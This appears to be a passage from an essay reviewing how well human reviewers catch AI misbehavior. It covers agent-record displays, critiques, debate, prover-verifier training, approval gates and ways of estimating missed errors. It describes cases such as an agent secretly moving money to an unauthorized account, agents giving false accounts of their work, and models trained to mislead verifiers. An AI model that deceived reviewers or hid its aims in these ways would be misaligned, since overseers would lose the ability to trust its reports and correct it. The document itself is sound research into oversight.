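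Testing Greenblatt's claim that appearance is improving faster than quality requires a comparison over time. Researchers could repeat the test on successive models, with the same reviewers and the same time per output. They would have to choose harder tasks for stronger models, because Greenblatt finds that misbehavior is most common near the limit of what a model can do. If he is right, reviewers should miss a growing share of errors on hard-to-check tasks. A steady or falling share would count against his claim and the third premise.

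Reading more transcripts may not reveal a model that hides its aims well. Hubinger recommends studying models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, because the researchers then know what an auditor should find. If auditors who weren't told about the flaw reliably found it, even when the model tried to conceal it, there would be less reason to think that concealed misbehavior goes unnoticed. But success on these models might not carry over to models with unintended flaws, as the failed detector in the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests.

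Misbehavior that is discovered late is another source of evidence. Whenever a customer complaint or an incident reveals a new kind of misbehavior, a developer could run its older audit on earlier traffic and record whether the audit would have caught it. Williams and colleagues did this for calculator hacking. A dozen such cases would give a rough estimate of how often audits catch the kinds of misbehavior that are eventually discovered, but the estimate would not cover kinds that are never discovered.

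## Which kinds of help make reviewers miss less

Help for reviewers makes a measured misbehavior rate more accurate if it lets them catch a larger share of bad outputs without raising many more false alarms. Studies often report reviewers' speed, confidence or overall accuracy instead, but none of these is a good substitute. For example, a reviewer's overall accuracy can improve just because they raise fewer false alarms, even if they miss as many bad outputs as before.

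### A clearer record of the agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser and shows its steps, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and they didn't get the right answer either. Many participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, and several checked it only when the final answer seemed odd.

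The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks.

| Display | Share of wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Written summary linked to screenshots | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst. But each display had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may account for some of the differences.

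For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the original display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and two of the four were wrong. The counts below follow from the paper's accuracy and confidence figures.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
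| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants caught errors faster with the new display but didn't catch more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few judgments, a moderate improvement could have gone undetected, and the difference in speed could be due to chance.

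Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's record, and they gave a green check mark to any requirement that the record wrongly listed as met. They suggest that these marks may have contributed to the higher confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

### Written critiques

A critique points out possible faults in an output, so the reviewer only has to confirm them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working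 with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

These results are encouraging because they concern the faults people found, not just how people felt about the help. But invented faults are a serious problem in an audit of rare misbehavior.

Critiques can also make reviewers less independent of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a paper submitted to a machine learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, but the closer ratings are what we would expect if the critique anchored everyone's judgment. If so, all four reviewers could miss a fault that the critique left out, and their agreement would be misleading.

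A model that writes critiques can also be fooled. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) presents an AI reviewer that found more planted errors in research papers than the systems it was compared with. But it and the other systems often failed when researchers tried to manipulate them. Greenblatt's AI reviewers also sometimes accepted an agent's false account of its work.

### Candidate answers and delegated subtasks

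*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested two kinds of help on questions about facts, long texts, specialist subjects and deception. It used the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, since human judgment should be most useful there.

Some people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model split each question into subtasks, gave them the ones where its confidence was low, and combined everything into a final answer. The table shows how often the resulting answers were right.

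| | No help | Two candidate answers | Delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model alone was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

When the model was right, people clearly did better if they saw the candidate answers. When it was wrong, the gain was about 5 points, which could be due to chance, and people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

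Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance on the model. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two gains overlap (6 to 29 points and −2 to 13 points). Still, an auditor mainly needs help with the cases in the second row, where the candidate answers helped little.

Delegation didn't have this asymmetry, but it produced no significant gain in either row. The researchers suggest that delegation reduced overreliance because people answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they also write that the interface showed the model's answer to each subtask, so this explanation is doubtful.

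Delegation failed completely on the deception questions, which asked whether an AI assistant's behavior in a transcript was suspicious. In one transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini divided the question into 14 subtasks about topics like spreadsheet columns and payment verification, and answered all of them itself. None covered whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, so the person had little chance to catch the problem. There were at most 30 deception questions, but this design would probably fail on a larger set too.

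Dividing the work between people and the model by type of misbehavior might be more useful. On a larger set of transcripts, unaided people were better at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation toward getting someone's email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links and wrong payment amounts. But the model's confidence didn't predict which deception cases it had judged correctly, so an auditor couldn't use low confidence to decide which ones to send to people.

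The researchers had removed the agents' written reasoning from these transcripts because it made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect. This suggests that more direct evidence can help reviewers more than advice does, at least when the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing.

### Arguments for both answers

Reviewers who know that a model is usually right may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether showing people both sides would help. They gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right for three of the four. Everyone could question a chatbot, and half first read arguments for both answers.

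People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The researchers found no significant benefit overall. Someone who always copied the model would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, though, reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

This improvement may come from general skepticism, which would also cause more false alarms. People who had read the arguments moved less toward the model's answer, and the study found no clear evidence that they were better at telling when to trust it.

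Of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, participants in the two groups together answered only 72 correctly, even with the chatbot's help. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Offering participants a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's long answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers after checking them, even when they were wrong. This happened whether or not the model also gave guidance on how to check its claims.

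### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Early results on debate depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of them. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't improve judges' accuracy on the QuALITY reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this situation. In later experiments without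 a hidden text, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

An auditor with access to the full record may therefore benefit less from debate than these judges did, unless the record is too long to read or requires skills the auditor lacks.

In two recent experiments, AI debate helped human judges assess claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In the debate experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

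| Experiment | Kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The evidence that debate helps more than a single adviser is stronger in the COVID-19 experiment, where the final difference of about 10 points was statistically significant. In the other experiment, the debate group started below chance, which left more room for improvement. It finished about 9 points ahead of the single-adviser group, but judging from the percentages, the two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so this difference could be due to chance.

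Combining judges' votes also helped. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of several people, the debate raised group accuracy from 43% to 63%. Accuracy reached 65% when they gave more weight to confident judges. Letting people discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy further.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Most of the other models showed no significant change when the researchers hadn't given them a prior belief about the topic. An auditor would therefore need to test a particular model before using it to judge debates.

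These experiments also don't show how debate would work when misbehavior is rare. People still chose the false statement 42% of the time after debates on unfamiliar topics. If auditors made mistakes at that rate on both good and bad outputs, and 2% of outputs were bad, they would flag about 42% of all outputs. Debate could add to the false alarms because one model has to argue that every output is bad, including the good ones.

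### Training for answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In a prover–verifier game, a stronger model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges whether they are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues in which this training also made solutions easier to check for people with limited time.

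However, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover to write convincing wrong solutions, and people judged these less accurately as training went on. So making a cooperative model's solutions easier to check doesn't show that reviewers will catch errors from a model that has learned to mislead them.

The verifier learns from solutions the researchers know to be right or wrong. That works for mathematics problems but is harder to do for an agent's account of a long, open-ended task.

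Training for checkability can also make a model less accurate. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax." *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to verify. The rewritten solutions appeared clearer and the system didn't become less accurate, but the researchers left tests with human reviewers to future work.

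For an audit, the rewriting model would also have to preserve mistakes. If it left out a faulty step, the solution might be easier to read, but the reviewer might also be more likely to miss the error.

### Human approval gates

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether human approval could stop faulty research before publication. They used AI agents to carry out 280 social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In one version, the agents worked without interruption. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for identifying cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

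In the main experiment, which ran each version 100 times, 72% of the uninterrupted runs ended in a critical failure, compared with 16% of the runs with human gates. The two versions also differed in their code, so the researchers used another 80 runs to separate the effects of the code and the gates. The table shows the failure rates.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
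| No fixed code | 45% | 70% |

The gates were associated with three fewer failures with fixed code and five fewer without it. These differences are in the same direction as the main result, but with only 20 runs in each group, they could be due to chance.

The definition of failure also favors the gates. If a person refused to approve a defective study, Zhu and colleagues counted the defect as contained and did not count the run as a failure. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad studies from being published, but a gatekeeper who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero. The failure rate doesn't show how many sound studies the gatekeepers held back.

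Other results suggest that the gates did catch real problems. In the version with gates and fixed code, 35 of the 100 runs lacked a credible method for identifying cause and effect, but only 16 runs counted as failures. The gates presumably stopped at least 19 of those 35. In the uninterrupted version, 69 runs lacked a credible method, so the gates and fixed code together also seem to have improved the studies.

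In one case, evidence helped the person who approved studies for publication catch a problem. The AI system had compared rural and urban residents to estimate the effect of a health insurance program on inflammation. The comparison made sense only if the two groups had been following similar trends before the program began, and a statistical test showed that they hadn't. Early drafts played down this problem, but the reviewer saw that it was unresolved and refused to approve the study.

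Three human experts also judged the outcome of each run. They weren't told which version had produced it, although a recorded refusal to publish would have revealed it. They agreed fairly well, and the majority decided the result. But if the gatekeeper and most of the experts missed the same flaw, the run counted as a success, so the true failure rates could be higher than the reported ones.

### Ways to measure misses

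To tell whether a form of help works, an auditor needs to estimate the share of bad outputs that reviewers catch with and without it. There are three main ways to do this.

The auditor can plant known errors among ordinary outputs and count how many the reviewers flag. *Beyond Imitation* uses this method because the researchers then know exactly what a reviewer should find. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. The auditor also needs to include outputs known to be acceptable, to check whether reviewers who catch more errors also raise more false alarms.

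Another approach is to wait for outcomes that reveal the truth, such as a customer discovering that a refund never arrived. The later ratings in the shopping experiment were similar. This approach tests reviewers on natural errors, but it can take a long time and misses errors that nobody discovers.

Reference labels based on outcomes can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues took some of their transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents try to complete a hidden harmful task. They labeled a transcript deceptive if the agent succeeded at the harmful task and non-deceptive if it completed only its ordinary task, so the second group could include failed sabotage attempts. Someone who noticed such an attempt and called it suspicious would be marked wrong.

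The auditor can also give a random sample of approved outputs to a second reviewer with more time and evidence. Suppose the first reviewers correctly flagged 100 of 10,000 outputs, and the second reviewer found five misses in a sample of 500 from the remaining 9,900. That rate implies about 99 misses among the 9,900, so the first reviewers caught about half of the misbehavior. With only five misses in the sample, the share they caught could plausibly be from about 30% to 76%.

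The second reviewer will probably miss some cases too. If the two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many cases neither found. Suppose the first finds 40 cases, the second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 30 of the first reviewer's 40 cases, or 75%. If the second reviewer also found 75% of all cases, there are about 67 in total. The two reviewers found 60 different cases between them, which leaves about seven that neither found.

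This calculation assumes that a case one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find. But both are likely to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, so the true number of misses is probably higher. The second reviewer should work without seeing the first reviewer's label, and should have evidence that could contradict the output, such as a command log. Otherwise, extra time might only make the reviewer more confident, as in the second study by Recchia and colleagues.

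### Are planted errors easier to spot?

Planted errors may make reviewers look better than they are. Changing one number in a finished report can leave other numbers that contradict it, whereas a model that makes a mistake early in its work may write the whole report to fit the mistake. The model's own errors have also survived whatever checks it made, and training on human approval may have favored the more convincing ones.

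Reviewers can also recognize artificial examples by their style. For one set of transcripts, Xu and colleagues created the non-deceptive examples by keeping the first three turns of a deceptive conversation and having GPT-4o-mini write the rest. A reviewer might then tell the two groups apart partly by writing style, which wouldn't help with real traffic. The failed detector in the experiment by Wen and colleagues is another reason to be cautious about deliberately created faults.

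But planted errors aren't always easier to catch. Programmers missed more than half of the silent defects described earlier. The difficulty depends on who designs the errors and what the designers are trying to test.

An auditor can check for this problem by mixing planted errors with natural ones from earlier audits and comparing how often new reviewers catch each kind. If they catch 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the natural ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch. The natural errors should include some that earlier reviewers missed and that were found through complaints or incidents.
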